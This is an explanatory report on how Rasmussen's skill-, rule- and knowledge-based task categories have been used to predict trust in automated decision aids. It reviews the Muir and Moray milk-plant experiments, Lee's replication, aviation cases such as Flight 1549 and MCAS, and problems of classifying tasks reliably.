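# How task category predicts trust in automated decision aids: skill-, rule- and knowledge-based tasks

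## What are skill-, rule- and knowledge-based tasks, and what is trust in a decision aid?

In 1983, the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen classified the ways people control their actions as skill-, rule- or knowledge-based. A person acts from skill when practice has made the action largely automatic, from rules when the situation is familiar and a stored procedure fits it, and from knowledge when no stored procedure fits and they have to reason out what to do. Rasmussen was describing people at work, but later writers applied the labels to the tasks themselves. They used a task's label, or task category, to predict how well an automated aid would perform on it and how far people would, or should, trust the aid.

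The usual prediction is roughly that skill- and rule-based tasks repeat, so designers can foresee the situations an aid will face. Knowledge-based tasks arise from situations nobody foresaw, so an aid is more likely to be wrong and people have more reason to be wary of it. This prediction combines a claim about the aid's accuracy with a claim about people's wariness, and either could be true without the other. Testing them requires care with the word "trust", which in ordinary speech can mean either an opinion about a machine or the act of depending on it.

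### Why a reactor engineer needed a model of people

Rasmussen worked in the electronics group at Risø, Denmark's national laboratory for nuclear energy. In the 1960s engineers treated the reliability of a nuclear plant as a technical matter of whether each component would keep working as designed. Kant (2016), in *The Human as a System Component in Nuclear Installations*, recounts how Rasmussen brought the operator into the calculation. No designer can list every combination of rare faults, and spare equipment for all of them would cost too much. A human operator can improvise. But the human element, which Rasmussen and a colleague called "the imp of the system", is also hard to predict, and may well misread an unfamiliar situation and make it worse.

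Computers made the problem more pressing. In a conventional control room each sensor had its own dial, and human-factors work consisted largely of arranging the dials and choosing the right knobs. Computer-driven displays could present the same plant data in many ways, so designers had to choose among them. In *The human data processor as a system component*, Rasmussen (1974) argued that to choose well, they needed some account of how operators handle information. He sketched the operator as two processors. The conscious one is slow and works step by step, and people use it in unique situations. The subconscious one has a far higher capacity and runs a continuous internal model of the surroundings, which lets a driver get through heavy traffic without being aware of what their hands are doing. The report opens with a passage in which the French writer Xavier de Maistre divides himself into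 a soul and a beast, and burns his fingers on hot tongs while the soul is lost in thought and the beast is making toast.

Much of the evidence behind this work came from real plants and repairs. *Cognitive engineering research at Risø from 1962–1979* describes a prototype digital console in a research reactor, field studies of electronic trouble-shooting and power plant control, and analyses of more than 645 reports of human error in the nuclear and aviation industries. By 1983, three levels of control had replaced the two processors. Rasmussen wanted a qualitative map that designers could use to identify which kind of behaviour a given display would prompt, with separate and more exact models for each kind, rather than one equation for the whole operator. The scheme was a tool for designing control rooms, and predictions about trust in machines came later.

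### Signals, signs and symbols

At the skill-based level, a person forms an intention and carries out the action without conscious control. Fast movements, such as handwriting, leave no time to correct each error from sensory feedback, so the body relies on an internal model that runs ahead of that feedback and uses perception mostly to keep the model up to date. People usually cannot explain how they perform these actions.

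Rule-based behaviour strings such routines together according to a rule, which may come from experience, another person's instructions or a problem the same person once solved. People can normally state the rule they are using, but they may never spell out the goal behind it, because the situation calls up a rule that worked last time. Knowledge-based behaviour begins when the known rules run out. The person then has to make the goal explicit, work out what state the system is in, think up possible plans and test them. They can test plans by physical trial and error, but more often they do it in their head, using a mental model of how the system works. Lintern and Motavalli (2018), in *Healthcare information systems*, write that skill-based behaviour involves no conscious processing between perception and action, rule-based behaviour relies on procedural instructions, and knowledge-based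 behaviour relies on explicit reasoning.

Each level also uses information differently, which Rasmussen thought interface designers had overlooked. He illustrated this with a single flowmeter on a control panel.

- An operator who is keeping the needle on its set point reads the meter as a **signal**. The distance between needle and set point is a quantity in space and time, and the hand responds to it continuously. It has no further meaning.
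- An operator who is running through a routine reads it as a **sign**. If the valve is open and the needle stands at one mark, all is well; if it stands at another, adjust the flow. If the valve is closed and the needle still shows some flow, recalibrate the meter. A sign points to an action by convention or past experience, and it cannot be used to work out anything new.
- Suppose the operator recalibrates and the needle still shows flow through a closed valve. No rule is left. The reading now has to serve as a **symbol**, standing for something in the physical system that the operator can reason about. Perhaps there is a leak.

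The needle is in the same position in the last two cases. Whether it is a sign or a symbol depends on the operator's expectations and goals, so a designer cannot determine which it is by improving the dial.

The flowmeter example also shows how control moves up from skill to rules to reasoning. When a person notices a mismatch, they look for a rule that covers it, and if the rule fails, they reason about the problem. Control also moves back down, because people carry out a reasoned plan through familiar procedures and practised movements. A solution that works can become a rule for next time, and with enough training parts of it may become automatic. This is one reason Rasmussen warned that the line between skill and rule is not sharp.

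Moving up from rule-based to knowledge-based behaviour is difficult. Rasmussen illustrated this with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. One operator told Congress that he had misinterpreted a high level on a gauge because he read it in light of the emergency procedures, which covered only the accidents the designers had anticipated. Another described the crew trying to decide which of several procedures applied. Nobody had written the procedure they needed, so they had to treat the instrument readings as symbols, but they kept treating them as signs.

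### One flight through the three levels

Holding an aircraft at a set altitude is skill-based for a trained pilot. When the nose drifts up, the pilot eases it down and can talk about something else while doing so. The altimeter and the horizon supply signals.

When an engine warning comes on in an Airbus A320, a cockpit system called ECAM displays the fault it has detected and a list of actions for the crew to take. The pilots recognise the fault and work through the list. This is rule-based behaviour, and the warning is a sign.

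On 15 January 2009, less than two minutes after US Airways Flight 1549 left New York's LaGuardia airport, geese entered both of the A320's engines at about 2,750 feet and destroyed nearly all their thrust. *Airbus SAS A320-214*, from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, describes how the crew responded. In Rasmussen's terms, which are not the investigators', the crew moved up through the levels. The first officer, who had just trained on the type, knew at once that a double engine failure was one of six serious events for which pilots had to use a paper handbook, and he quickly found the right checklist, which was still rule-based work. But the checklist was suited to a failure at cruising height, where a crew would have more time. It called for a restart attempt at 300 knots, and the aircraft was too low to dive for that speed. The crew completed nine of the fifteen steps in the checklist's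 first part and never reached the pages on ditching. No checklist existed for losing both engines at low altitude.

The captain therefore had to reason about where to land. Controllers offered him several runways at LaGuardia and then one at Teterboro in New Jersey. He had to set the goal (a landing people could survive), estimate how far the aircraft would glide, and compare the places within reach. He judged that the aircraft was too low and too slow to reach any runway, and chose the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived, five with serious injuries (NTSB, 2010). The FAA's *US Airways Flight 1549 Accident Board Findings* (2025) reprints the NTSB's conclusion that the river gave the best chance of survival.

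The captain had trouble holding his intended airspeed on the final approach, which the board attributed partly to workload and stress. Holding a speed is one of the most skill-based tasks in flying. So a hard knowledge-based problem can impair skill-based performance, and a single stretch of work may well involve all three kinds of behaviour at once.

### Decision aids, expert systems and planning aids

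A decision aid is a system that gives a person information, a diagnosis, a recommendation or a plan to use in deciding. For example, ECAM reports a fault and lists actions for the pilots to carry out. It works at the level of rules. Its designers identified some of its limits in advance, since the handbook's back cover lists the events for which crews should use paper procedures instead.

An expert system is a decision aid that draws conclusions from encoded specialist knowledge, classically written as if-then rules. Gauci's *A fuzzy-based site selection framework for emergency landings of commercial aircraft* describes a system close to this classic type, for nearly the same problem the captain faced. After a total loss of thrust, the system estimates the risk of each landing site within gliding distance, including unconventional sites, and shows the crew a ranked list. It is designed to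 mimic how airline pilots think, using fuzzy logic, a method for reasoning with conditions that can be partly true, such as a runway being "rather short".

Planning aids propose a sequence of actions, such as a route, a schedule or an allocation. One example is NASA's Emergency Landing Planner. *The Emergency Landing Planner Experiment* (Meuleau, Neukom and colleagues, 2011) explains that the planner scatters about 1,000 points through the airspace between the damaged aircraft and the runways it might reach, and joins them with some 100,000 possible path segments. A risk model scores each segment for factors such as weather, runway length, the handling of the damaged aircraft and the danger to people below. A search then finds and ranks the least risky routes in under six seconds. Dao (2015) adds that the planner shows the main risks behind each option, which matters because the pilots remain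 responsible for the flight.

Five airline crews tested the planner and simpler aids in a full-motion simulator. In a few of the hardest bad-weather cases, crews took more than 20 minutes to decide with only a list of nearby airports, and four or five minutes with the planner. In mild weather the planner brought no measurable gain, but the pilots preferred it there too. Meuleau and colleagues caution that five crews are too few for firm conclusions. The version they tested searched only recognised airports and runways, so it would not have suggested the Hudson River, where Flight 1549 landed. They saw no reason in principle why fields or waterways could not be added.

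Planning aids are also used outside the cockpit. Lintern and Motavalli discuss a scheduler that the US military used for evacuating patients. On large problems, it produced better schedules with less effort. But building schedules by hand had given staff a sense of which aircraft and crews could be spared. The new system prevented that learning, so staff were poorly prepared to repair the plan when an urgent case disrupted it.

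### Trust, reliance, reliability and calibration

From here on, this report uses the definition of trust in Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of research on people and automation. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. Both conditions matter. For example, a pilot who can see the runway and has two good engines faces little uncertainty or danger, and so has little need to trust a landing planner. The agent can be a person or a machine.

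Trust is an attitude, while reliance is the act of following the aid's output or leaving it in control. According to Lee and See, beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and the person acts on that intention if circumstances allow. Workload, lack of time or the person's confidence in their own ability can prevent that last step.

Two flights show why the difference between trusting an aid and using it matters. In December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure over Colorado, and Garmin's Autoland, a system that can land an aircraft by itself, took over. Flying's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* reports that the two pilots were conscious and chose to leave the system engaged and watch it because flying conditions were complex. It landed them safely. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025),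 citing the company, reported that this was the system's first emergency use. The pilots relied on Autoland, but it is less clear how much they trusted it, since pilots who doubted it might have done the same if they had enough else to worry about. On Flight 1549, the crew ignored repeated collision and terrain alerts. They had no thrust to climb with and no attention to spare, and nothing suggests they thought the alerts were false, so counting their responses would have been a poor measure of their trust.

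An aid's reliability is how often its output is correct under stated conditions. The conditions matter because the same aid can do well in some and badly in others. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the aid can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the aid's capability overtrust, which can lead people to depend on a machine when they should not. They cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after the automated navigation failed, until it ran aground. Distrust is the opposite error. Operators in some paper mills, for example, rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits the controllers could have provided.

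Suppose, for example, that a landing planner is used in 100 emergencies, 50 routine and 50 unusual. Its first choice is sound in 48 of the routine cases (96%) and 32 of the unusual ones (64%), so it is 80% reliable overall. Four pilots, each deciding alone, would choose well in 35 of the 50 cases of each kind (70%). Each pilot follows the planner whenever they expect it to be right more than 70% of the time.

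| Pilot | Expected reliability, routine / unusual | What the pilot does | Sound choices out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% / 95% | Always follows the planner | 48 + 32 = 80 |
| B | 50% / 50% | Never follows it | 35 + 35 = 70 |
| C | 80% / 80% | Always follows it | 48 + 32 = 80 |
| D | 96% / 64% | Follows it in routine cases only | 48 + 35 = 83 |

Pilot B trusts the planner too little and loses 13 sound choices in the routine cases. Pilot A trusts it too much and loses three sound choices in the unusual cases. A expects about five of the hundred recommendations to be bad, but 20 are. Pilot C's estimate is exactly right on average, but C does no better than A, because a single figure for all conditions is too low for the routine cases and too high for the unusual ones. Pilot D's trust changes with the conditions, a property that Lee and See call temporal specificity, and D does better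 than the other three. This requires D to tell which kind of emergency it is before the outcome is known. Later writers hoped that the task category could be used to tell this in advance.

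## How did the three categories enter the theory of trust in machines?

Rasmussen's categories entered research on trust in machines through Bonnie Muir, a doctoral student in Neville Moray's group at Toronto in the 1980s. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, a review from the European air traffic agency Eurocontrol, credits that group with starting experimental research on trust between people and machines. In papers published in 1987 and 1994, Muir built her theory from a sociologist's account of what people expect of one another and three psychologists' account of how trust grows between partners. She used Rasmussen's categories to subdivide one of those expectations.

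### What people expect of a machine

The sociologist Bernard Barber argued in 1983 that to trust is to hold three expectations: persistence, technical competence and fiduciary responsibility. In *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, Jieun Lee (2020) explains how Muir applied these expectations to machines.

Persistence, the most general expectation, is that the natural and social order will continue, so that physical laws will hold, human life will survive and others will behave decently. Muir extended the expectation of decent behavior to computers. Airline passengers rarely think about persistence, but they would not board if they doubted that air would keep supporting the plane's wings.

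Technical competence is the expectation that someone can do their job, as when a patient expects a surgeon to operate well. Fiduciary responsibility is the expectation that someone with a duty to us will put our interests before their own. A skilled surgeon may still recommend an operation because it pays well. A machine has no interests of its own, so for fiduciary responsibility the user is trusting the people who designed it. The designers of a navigation app, for example, could include every road and still send drivers past shops whose owners pay for the traffic.

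Barber had observed that competence may involve everyday routine performance, technical facility or expert knowledge. Muir linked competence to Rasmussen's three levels, which match Barber's list fairly well. In her model, a person can expect a machine to be competent at skill-, rule- or knowledge-based behaviour, and can hold one of these expectations without the others. Muir therefore uses the levels in a slightly different sense, to describe the kind of performance a person expects from the machine.

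A driver supervising a car that drives itself may trust it to stay in the middle of its lane on a bend, which is skill-based work when a person does it, and to stop at red lights, which is rule-based. If a landslide then blocks the road and the cars ahead start turning round on the verge, the driver may take the wheel because they do not trust the car to work out what to do, which is knowledge-based.

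### How the expectations grow

Muir drew on a 1985 study of close relationships by John Rempel, John Holmes and Mark Zanna to explain how trust grows. They proposed that trust between partners passes through three stages. The first is predictability, when one partner has acted consistently and the other expects this to continue. The second is dependability, when the other looks past particular acts to the partner's character. The partner has come through when something was at stake, and now seems reliable. The third is faith, when trust goes beyond the evidence and extends to situations the couple has never faced.

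Muir crossed Barber's expectations with these stages to make a grid. In the version that Lee reprints, technical competence has a single row, running from predictable behaviour, through a dependable nature, to the belief that the machine will stay dependable in future. Rasmussen's levels split that row into three. For the self-driving car, the driver's nine expectations might look like this:

| Competence at | Predictability | Dependability | Faith |
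|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based behaviour | It has held its lane on this road every day | It is good at holding a lane | It will hold its lane on roads it has never driven |
| Rule-based behaviour | It has stopped at every red light so far | It obeys traffic signals | It will obey signals in a country it has never been to |
| Knowledge-based behaviour | It found a sensible way round the last two obstructions | It is good at working out what to do | It will cope with emergencies nobody has thought of |

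The bottom row is the hardest to fill in from experience. The car takes a bend every minute but encounters a landslide perhaps once, so the driver sees plenty of evidence of its skill and almost none of its knowledge. This lack of evidence gives a cautious driver a reason to withhold trust, but it also means an optimistic driver has no record of failures to contradict their view of the car's knowledge.

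### Why the model does not rank the levels

In Muir's model, a person can trust one machine to different degrees at different levels. Lee and See later used the term functional specificity for trust that distinguishes between a machine's functions, sub-functions and modes. This distinction helps in applying one of Muir's 1987 recommendations, which was to identify where a person's trust is poorly calibrated and correct it in training. For example, a driver who trusts the car equally in everything needs training on how it handles landslides, but not on how it handles lanes.

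The model does not, however, require trust to fall from skill to knowledge. Suppose a chess program moves its pieces with a cheap robot arm. A player could reasonably trust it to find a strong move in a position nobody has seen before, but also expect it to knock over pieces. That player trusts its knowledge more than its skill, and the model allows for this as well as for the cautious driver.

The usual ordering requires the further assumption that machines actually do worse as tasks move from skill to rules to knowledge. The engineer Mary Cummings later ranked tasks along these lines by how well they suit automation. Even if machines do get worse, people's trust will fall only if they notice the difference or already expect it. The link between task category and reliability therefore needs to be tested separately from the link between reliability and trust.

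The reliability link is the claim that aids are correct less often on rule-based tasks than on skill-based ones, and less often still on knowledge-based ones. Evidence that aids do equally well or better on knowledge-based tasks, across a broad sample of tasks and conditions, would refute it. Because the claim is about a general tendency, a single very accurate aid is not enough to refute it. For the claim to be testable, researchers have to assign the categories before they see how the aids perform. If they label a task knowledge-based because aids fail at it, no result could count against the link. The claim about how far people *should* trust an aid depends only on this link, since well-calibrated trust follows reliability.

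According to the trust link, people trust aids less on rule-based tasks than on skill-based ones, and least on knowledge-based ones. This would be false if people who used or judged aids for all three kinds of task trusted them equally, or trusted them most on the knowledge-based tasks. If trust did fall from skill-based to knowledge-based tasks, the reason might be that people had noticed the aids making more mistakes. If so, the fall should disappear when the aids are equally accurate on all three kinds of task and people can see that they are. If it remained, the kind of task would be affecting trust for some other reason.

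### A milk plant with a faulty pump

Whether a change in a machine's reliability affects a person's trust depends on what the person can see of the machine's competence. In *Trust in automation. Part II*, Muir and Moray (1996) examined this in two experiments with a simulated milk pasteurisation plant.

Raw milk flows into a vat, and a pump sends it to a heater. A three-way valve sorts the heated milk by temperature. In the version of the plant that Lee later rebuilt, milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius counts as pasteurised and goes to the output vat. Hotter milk is burnt and goes to waste, while cooler milk returns to the start. The operator tries to pasteurise as much milk as possible without letting the first vat run dry. They set the heating by hand, but can control the pump rate either by hand or with an automatic controller that matches it to the incoming flow.

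Muir and Moray gave the pump two kinds of error. A control error made it deliver a different flow from the one requested, and a display error made it show a different flow from the real one. Either error could be constant or variable. In Lee's version, a pump with a constant control error always delivers 10% too much, so a request for 20 litres a second produces 22. A variable control error moves the flow randomly around the requested figure. Combining three states of the control (exact, constant error, variable error) with the same three states of the display gives nine different plants. Operators ran the plant and rated the pump's competence, predictability and dependability, among other qualities, and their overall trust in it. There were probably fewer than twelve operators, since Lee describes the twelve students in the first replication as an increase.

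The operators based their trust mainly on perceived competence. They mostly used the automatic controller when they trusted it and took over by hand when they did not, and they watched it less closely the more they trusted it. With a few exceptions, trust changed little with experience. Lewis, Sycara and Walker, in *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, add that variable faults reduced trust more than large constant ones in these experiments. One plausible reason is that an operator can learn to correct for a pump that always delivers 10% too much, but not for one with random errors.

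Any sign of incompetence in the pump significantly lowered operators' trust in it, even when the fault had no effect on the plant's overall performance. This reaction may be reasonable, because a pump with one visible fault may well have others that have not shown up yet. Still, trust can fall while the reliability of the output stays the same. People could lose trust in an aid that is usually right about unusual problems because it words its advice clumsily. They could also go on trusting an aid whose frequent errors take months to come to light.

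Muir and Moray also asked how far distrust spreads. If the pump's display was bad, operators came to distrust the pump's control as well, even when the control worked perfectly. Their distrust did not extend to independent automatic components of the plant. Lee notes, for example, that Muir and Moray found no significant effect for the three-way valve. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* warns that spreading distrust can lead operators to monitor a machine more than necessary and override its good decisions.

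This complicates the idea that people trust a machine separately at each level. The operators distinguished between machines, but they distinguished less between the functions of a single pump. If the self-driving car drifts in its lane, the driver might likewise stop trusting its choice of route, even if the two functions run on separate software. So when one machine performs several kinds of task, distrust of one function could blur the differences in trust that those kinds of task would otherwise produce.

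### Which stage comes first?

Muir had expected trust in machines to grow as it does between partners, starting with predictability and ending with faith. Muir and Moray tested this by checking which rating best predicted operators' overall trust as they gained experience. They found the reverse order, with faith the best predictor at first, followed by dependability and then predictability. It makes some sense that people start with a general belief about how well an unfamiliar machine will perform and look at its specific actions later, since at first they have no record to judge it by.

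Lee repeated the experiment about three decades later with twelve male students at the University of Tsukuba in Japan. Each trained for at least eight sessions and then ran all nine plants, rating the pump after every run. Three students lost control of the vat level and crashed the plant, which left nine students for the analysis. The table shows what share of the differences in overall trust between operators each rating explained on its own.

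| When operators rated the pump | Predictability | Dependability | Faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| After first using the automatic pump | 42% | 90% | 45% |
| After the first training session | 83% | 92% | 69% |
| After the last training session | 42% | 86% | 26% |
| After the experimental plant with no errors | 69% | 90% | 52% |

Dependability, rather than faith, was the best predictor throughout. Lee, Yamani and colleagues published this result in *Revisiting human-machine trust* (2021), which appeared in the same journal as Muir and Moray's original study. In *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* (2022), Long, Lee and colleagues describe it as a failure to replicate the original finding and call for further replication attempts.

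Lee suggests that people have changed since the 1980s, when automation was far less familiar. Lee's students left the pump on automatic about 64% of the time, compared with about 12% in the original experiments. Lee also considers other explanations, including low self-confidence at manual control, cultural differences, and differences between the two simulations. The rebuilt plant used a lower default flow, which may have made errors harder to spot. Most of the students knew something was wrong but could not tell control errors from display errors.

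The wording of the questionnaire may also explain part of the result. The dependability question asked how far operators could "count on the pump to do its job", and the overall question asked how far they trusted the pump. Many people would hear these as the same question and answer them alike. The percentages are also much less exact than they look, because there were only nine operators and the ratings rose and fell together.

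The same problem affects Lee's other disagreement with Muir and Moray. In eight of the nine plants, responsibility predicted trust better than competence did. But the responsibility question was whether the pump did the task it was designed for and kept up the volume of milk in the system, which has little to do with putting someone else's interests first. It is closer to a second question about competence, and answers to the two questions were strongly correlated (0.79, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The result therefore gives little reason to doubt that operators base their trust on how well they think the machine works.

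Another part of Lee's data fits the original finding about harmless faults. Operators gave the pump an average trust rating of 83 out of 100 when its display was accurate and 75 when the display varied at random, although the display errors had no significant effect on their scores. A constant control error reduced their scores to about 91, compared with about 95 for a variable one, but the type of control error had no significant overall effect on trust. These operators seem to have responded more to what they saw on the screen than to how the pump affected their scores, though the sample is too small to put much weight on this.

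Lee's next study used a driving simulator, where drivers supervised a partly automated car. Some received a detailed explanation of the system beforehand and others a brief one. The car failed either because it had reached a known design limit, such as trouble detecting lane markings in bad weather, or because it malfunctioned. Lee's third study returned to the milk plant with engineering students, half of them men and half women. In both studies, dependability was again the best predictor of trust early on and at most later points. The exception was in the third study, where faith became the best predictor among students who felt they understood how all the plant's subsystems worked.

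The order of the stages remains unsettled, but neither Muir and Moray nor Lee found that trust starts with predictability, as Muir had proposed. If people instead begin with a general judgement that a machine will cope, or that they can count on it, they may apply that judgement to every task it performs. Their trust would then differ between task categories only after they had seen the machine succeed at some tasks and fail at others, if it differed at all.

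### Why one plant cannot test the effect of category

None of these experiments compared categories of task. The automatic pump controller keeps a flow at the right value, much as Rasmussen's operator kept a flowmeter's needle on its set point, and this is about as skill-based as a task can be. The pump's control and display are separate functions, but separating them does not separate skill-, rule- and knowledge-based tasks. Muir had divided competence by Rasmussen's levels in theory, but the items in the questionnaire Lee adapted from Muir and Moray covered only whether the pump performed its function properly and produced the requested flow. In the driving simulator, the automation was still mainly for moment-to-moment control, this time of a vehicle.

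The pump controller also differs from the usual decision aid in that it acts on the milk directly, and the operator decides whether to leave it in control. The usual aid provides a diagnosis or a plan, which the user has to decide whether to believe and may be able to check the reasoning behind first.

If researchers added a knowledge-based task to the plant, they would have only one task in each category and could not separate the effect of the category from everything else that differs between the tasks. Suppose the operators trusted an aid for diagnosing unfamiliar faults less than they trusted the pump controller. The diagnosis might be a knowledge-based task, but it might also be harder or involve higher stakes, or the aid might have made more visible mistakes. Distrust could also spread from one function to the other if the operators saw both as parts of one machine.

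A fair test of the link between task category and trust needs several different tasks in each category and aids that operators recognize as separate. The aids' accuracy also needs to vary independently of the category, so that some aids are good at knowledge-based tasks and others are poor at skill-based ones. The researchers would have to sort the tasks into categories before starting the test.

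## Can a task be assigned to one category?

Researchers have to sort tasks into the three categories before they can test either link. Rasmussen left no procedure for this because he was classifying people's behaviour, not their tasks. In his flowmeter example, an operator can respond to the same needle position with different kinds of behaviour, depending on what the operator expects and wants. Calling a task "rule-based" therefore means that certain people, using certain equipment, usually do it by following rules. The label may not fit if the people, equipment or circumstances change.

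### One task, several levels

A task's category depends on the experience of the person doing it. A learner driver has to think hard about how to pull away on a hill, which makes the task knowledge-based. After a few lessons the driver remembers a sequence of steps (rule-based), and after a few years can do it while talking to a passenger (skill-based). Rasmussen compared his levels with the psychologist Paul Fitts's phases of learning, which run from an early phase of thinking to a final one in which the action needs little thought. If researchers gave the same aid to novices and experts, they might be studying two categories of task without realizing it.

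Most jobs also mix the levels from one moment to the next. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2008) describes how Rasmussen and a colleague watched experienced electricians look for faults. Much of the time the electricians used practised skills, such as handling a voltmeter. When that was not enough, they tried rules learned over the years, such as checking first that the device was plugged in. When the rules also failed, they reasoned from what they knew about the device and about electronics. A single label for fault-finding would cover an aid that reads voltages, an aid that runs through a checklist and an aid that diagnoses faults nobody has seen before, though there is little reason to expect the three to be equally reliable.

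A task's category also depends on the equipment. Vicente and Rasmussen, in *On Applying the Skills, Rules, Knowledge Framework to Interface Design*, recommend displays that support all three levels without forcing people to work at a higher level than the task demands. A poor display can make a routine check require problem-solving, and a decision aid can reduce problem-solving to a routine check. The captain of Flight 1549 had to reason about where to land, but a crew with a ranked list of landing sites might only have to check the top entry and follow it. Anyone categorizing a task therefore also has to specify whether the category describes the work with or without the aid.

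A person and a machine may do the same task in different ways. A hiker who finds an unfamiliar plant may have to reason from its leaves and flowers to a likely family, while a phone app can compare a photograph with patterns learned from thousands of labelled pictures. The task is knowledge-based for the hiker, but we can predict little from that about how well the app will do.

Sometimes the machine's simpler method is a weakness. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) treats MCAS, a flight-control system on the Boeing 737 MAX, as the machine equivalent of rule-based behaviour. MCAS was meant to push the nose down when the aircraft came close to a stall. If the wing met the air at too steep an angle, the autopilot was off and the flaps were fully retracted, it trimmed the nose down for 8.5 seconds, and it repeated this for as long as the conditions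 held. In the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crashes, a sensor indicated a steep angle from the start of the flight, while the aircraft accelerated and climbed normally. According to van Paassen and colleagues, a person who saw those signals and knew how aircraft fly would have concluded that the sensor was broken. Deciding whether the aircraft was stalling required that kind of reasoning on those two flights, but MCAS could only check its conditions, and it lowered the nose because they were met.

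van Paassen and colleagues concluded that the automation of the time needed describing only at the skill and rule levels, with people supplying the knowledge-based control. That fits autopilots and MCAS, but it is out of date as a general statement about AI, since some systems now work through unfamiliar problems step by step.

### Brain activity in air traffic controllers

More careful labelling can help only if the skill, rule and knowledge levels are more than convenient labels. Borghini, Aricò and colleagues (2017), in *EEG-Based Cognitive Control Behaviour Assessment*, looked for a physical difference between the levels using EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They tested 15 expert air traffic controllers, aged about 40 on average, and 22 students in their final year of training in Toulouse. Each person handled simulated traffic for 45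 minutes, during which the researchers staged two events for each level.

| Intended level | First event | Second event |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Measure the distance between two aircraft with an on-screen tool | Display the planned route of every aircraft |
| Rule | A pilot asks to climb out of turbulence, which would cause a conflict with another aircraft | A pilot asks to descend, with a similar conflict |
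| Knowledge | An aircraft leaves its planned route, but its pilot insists it is on course | A pilot reports dodging another aircraft, but the radar shows neither that aircraft nor the manoeuvre |

Three events came in light traffic and three in moderate traffic, so that a difference between kinds of event would not simply reflect how busy the controller was. The researchers measured two brain rhythms, theta and frontal alpha. They took theta at the front of the head as a sign of working memory and decision-making, and theta further back as a sign of memory for procedures. They linked frontal alpha to attention. On average, the frontal rhythms differed between the skill events and the other two kinds. No single measure separated the rule events from the knowledge events.

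Borghini and colleagues then trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples, on one event of each kind and tested it on the other three, then swapped the two sets. They scored it by the area under the ROC curve, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. For the experts, the classifier separated every pair of levels significantly better than it did with randomly shuffled labels (p < 0.002). This is evidence that the recordings contain some information about the level, but weaker evidence that the classifier could label a single event reliably, because a classifier can consistently beat chance and still make many mistakes.

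Most of the students missed the first knowledge event, so the classifier had only their skill and rule events to sort. It again performed better than chance, but it separated the two less well than it did for the experts. The students also showed more theta activity, which Borghini and colleagues attribute to the students having to process more information for the same events. This fits Rasmussen's view that a task's level depends partly on the person doing it.

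The classifier's success has other possible explanations. Each skill event began with an instruction from the experimenters, and carrying out an instruction is arguably closer to following a rule than to keeping a needle on its set point. The rule and knowledge events began with something a pilot said or did. The classifier may therefore have detected the difference between using a screen tool and dealing with pilots, at least when it separated skill events from the rest. Borghini and colleagues concede that the events were not "pure", since the controllers had to handle other traffic throughout.

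### What finished work leaves out

Few researchers who sort tasks or errors have brain recordings. They usually have a description, an accident report or a finished piece of work. Panko describes this problem in research on spreadsheet errors, where the evidence is nearly always a completed file. The file doesn't record what the person who made it was thinking. Rasmussen and his colleague could follow the electricians' thinking because they studied the work as it happened.

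Suppose a spreadsheet cell divides profit by costs instead of sales. The person who built it may have clicked on the wrong column, reused a formula that suited last year's report, or reasoned badly about an unfamiliar accounting question, and the cell would look the same in each case. Panko doubts that anyone could justify classifying such errors as rule-based or knowledge-based from the file alone. He adds that Rasmussen's levels suit only experienced people, because novices may know few rules and may not understand the subject well enough to reason about it.

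Finished work also gives a distorted picture of which errors people make. Panko describes a 1984 study in which Allwood followed students as they solved mathematical problems and counted 327 errors. About six in ten were errors of execution, such as a miscalculation. The students caught 83% of these as they worked, so execution errors made up only 29% of the errors left at the end.

Watching people work can help researchers categorize tasks. For *Skills, rules and knowledge in aircraft maintenance* (2002), researchers observed 25 aircraft mechanics to identify the opportunities for error at each stage of the job. They then compared these opportunities with 99 errors that 72 mechanics had reported. Observation gives a much better idea of what the work demands, although the researchers still had to classify reported errors they had not seen.

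### How well raters agree

Panko argues that a classification has failed if different people cannot apply it consistently. He says the usual goal is 90% agreement and suggests that 70% may be enough for an exploratory study.

Haar (2013), in *Developing of a qualitative classification method for usability errors after Rasmussen*, tried to meet this requirement with a decision scheme for sorting the problems people had while using a product. Three raters applied the scheme, but they did not agree well enough to show that it was reliable. Haar found no systematic flaw in the scheme and concluded that the raters had too little information. One of the most important things they didn't know was what the user had been trying to do.

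*Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (Ergai, 2013) describes a much larger test, which used a related scheme for classifying the human causes of accidents. For the test, 125 trained coders sorted 95 short descriptions of causes, taken from real reports, into 19 categories. These include skill-based error, which involves no conscious thought, and decision error, which does. HFACS does not separate rule-based from knowledge-based errors, so the coders did not have to make that distinction.

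Ergai measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.67 for the 19 categories overall, but only 0.56 for skill-based error and 0.46 for decision error. When 59 coders repeated the exercise two weeks later, kappa for these two categories was much the same (0.54 and 0.46). In one description, an experienced worker forgot to clear a tank of vapours before cutting into it. About 81% of the coders called this a skill-based error and 18% a decision error. Ergai thinks better training would help. It might, but training cannot tell coders what the person was thinking, which a one-sentence description often leaves out.

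*The nature and causes of unintended events reported at ten emergency departments* reports roughly similar agreement for hospital incidents. Raters who sorted root causes with the Eindhoven Classification Model reached a kappa of 0.70 for its main categories and 0.63 for the complete set. Those figures cover every kind of cause, so the raters may have agreed less about whether a person was working at the skill-, rule- or knowledge-based level.

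Inconsistent labels can hide a real effect. Suppose that aids are right on 90% of rule-based tasks and 60% of knowledge-based ones, and that researchers study equal numbers of each but mislabel a quarter of each kind. The aids will then appear to be right on 82.5% of the "rule-based" tasks (three-quarters of 90 plus a quarter of 60) and 67.5% of the "knowledge-based" ones, which reduces the gap from 30 points to 15. If the raters already know how the aids performed, their labels can instead exaggerate the gap.

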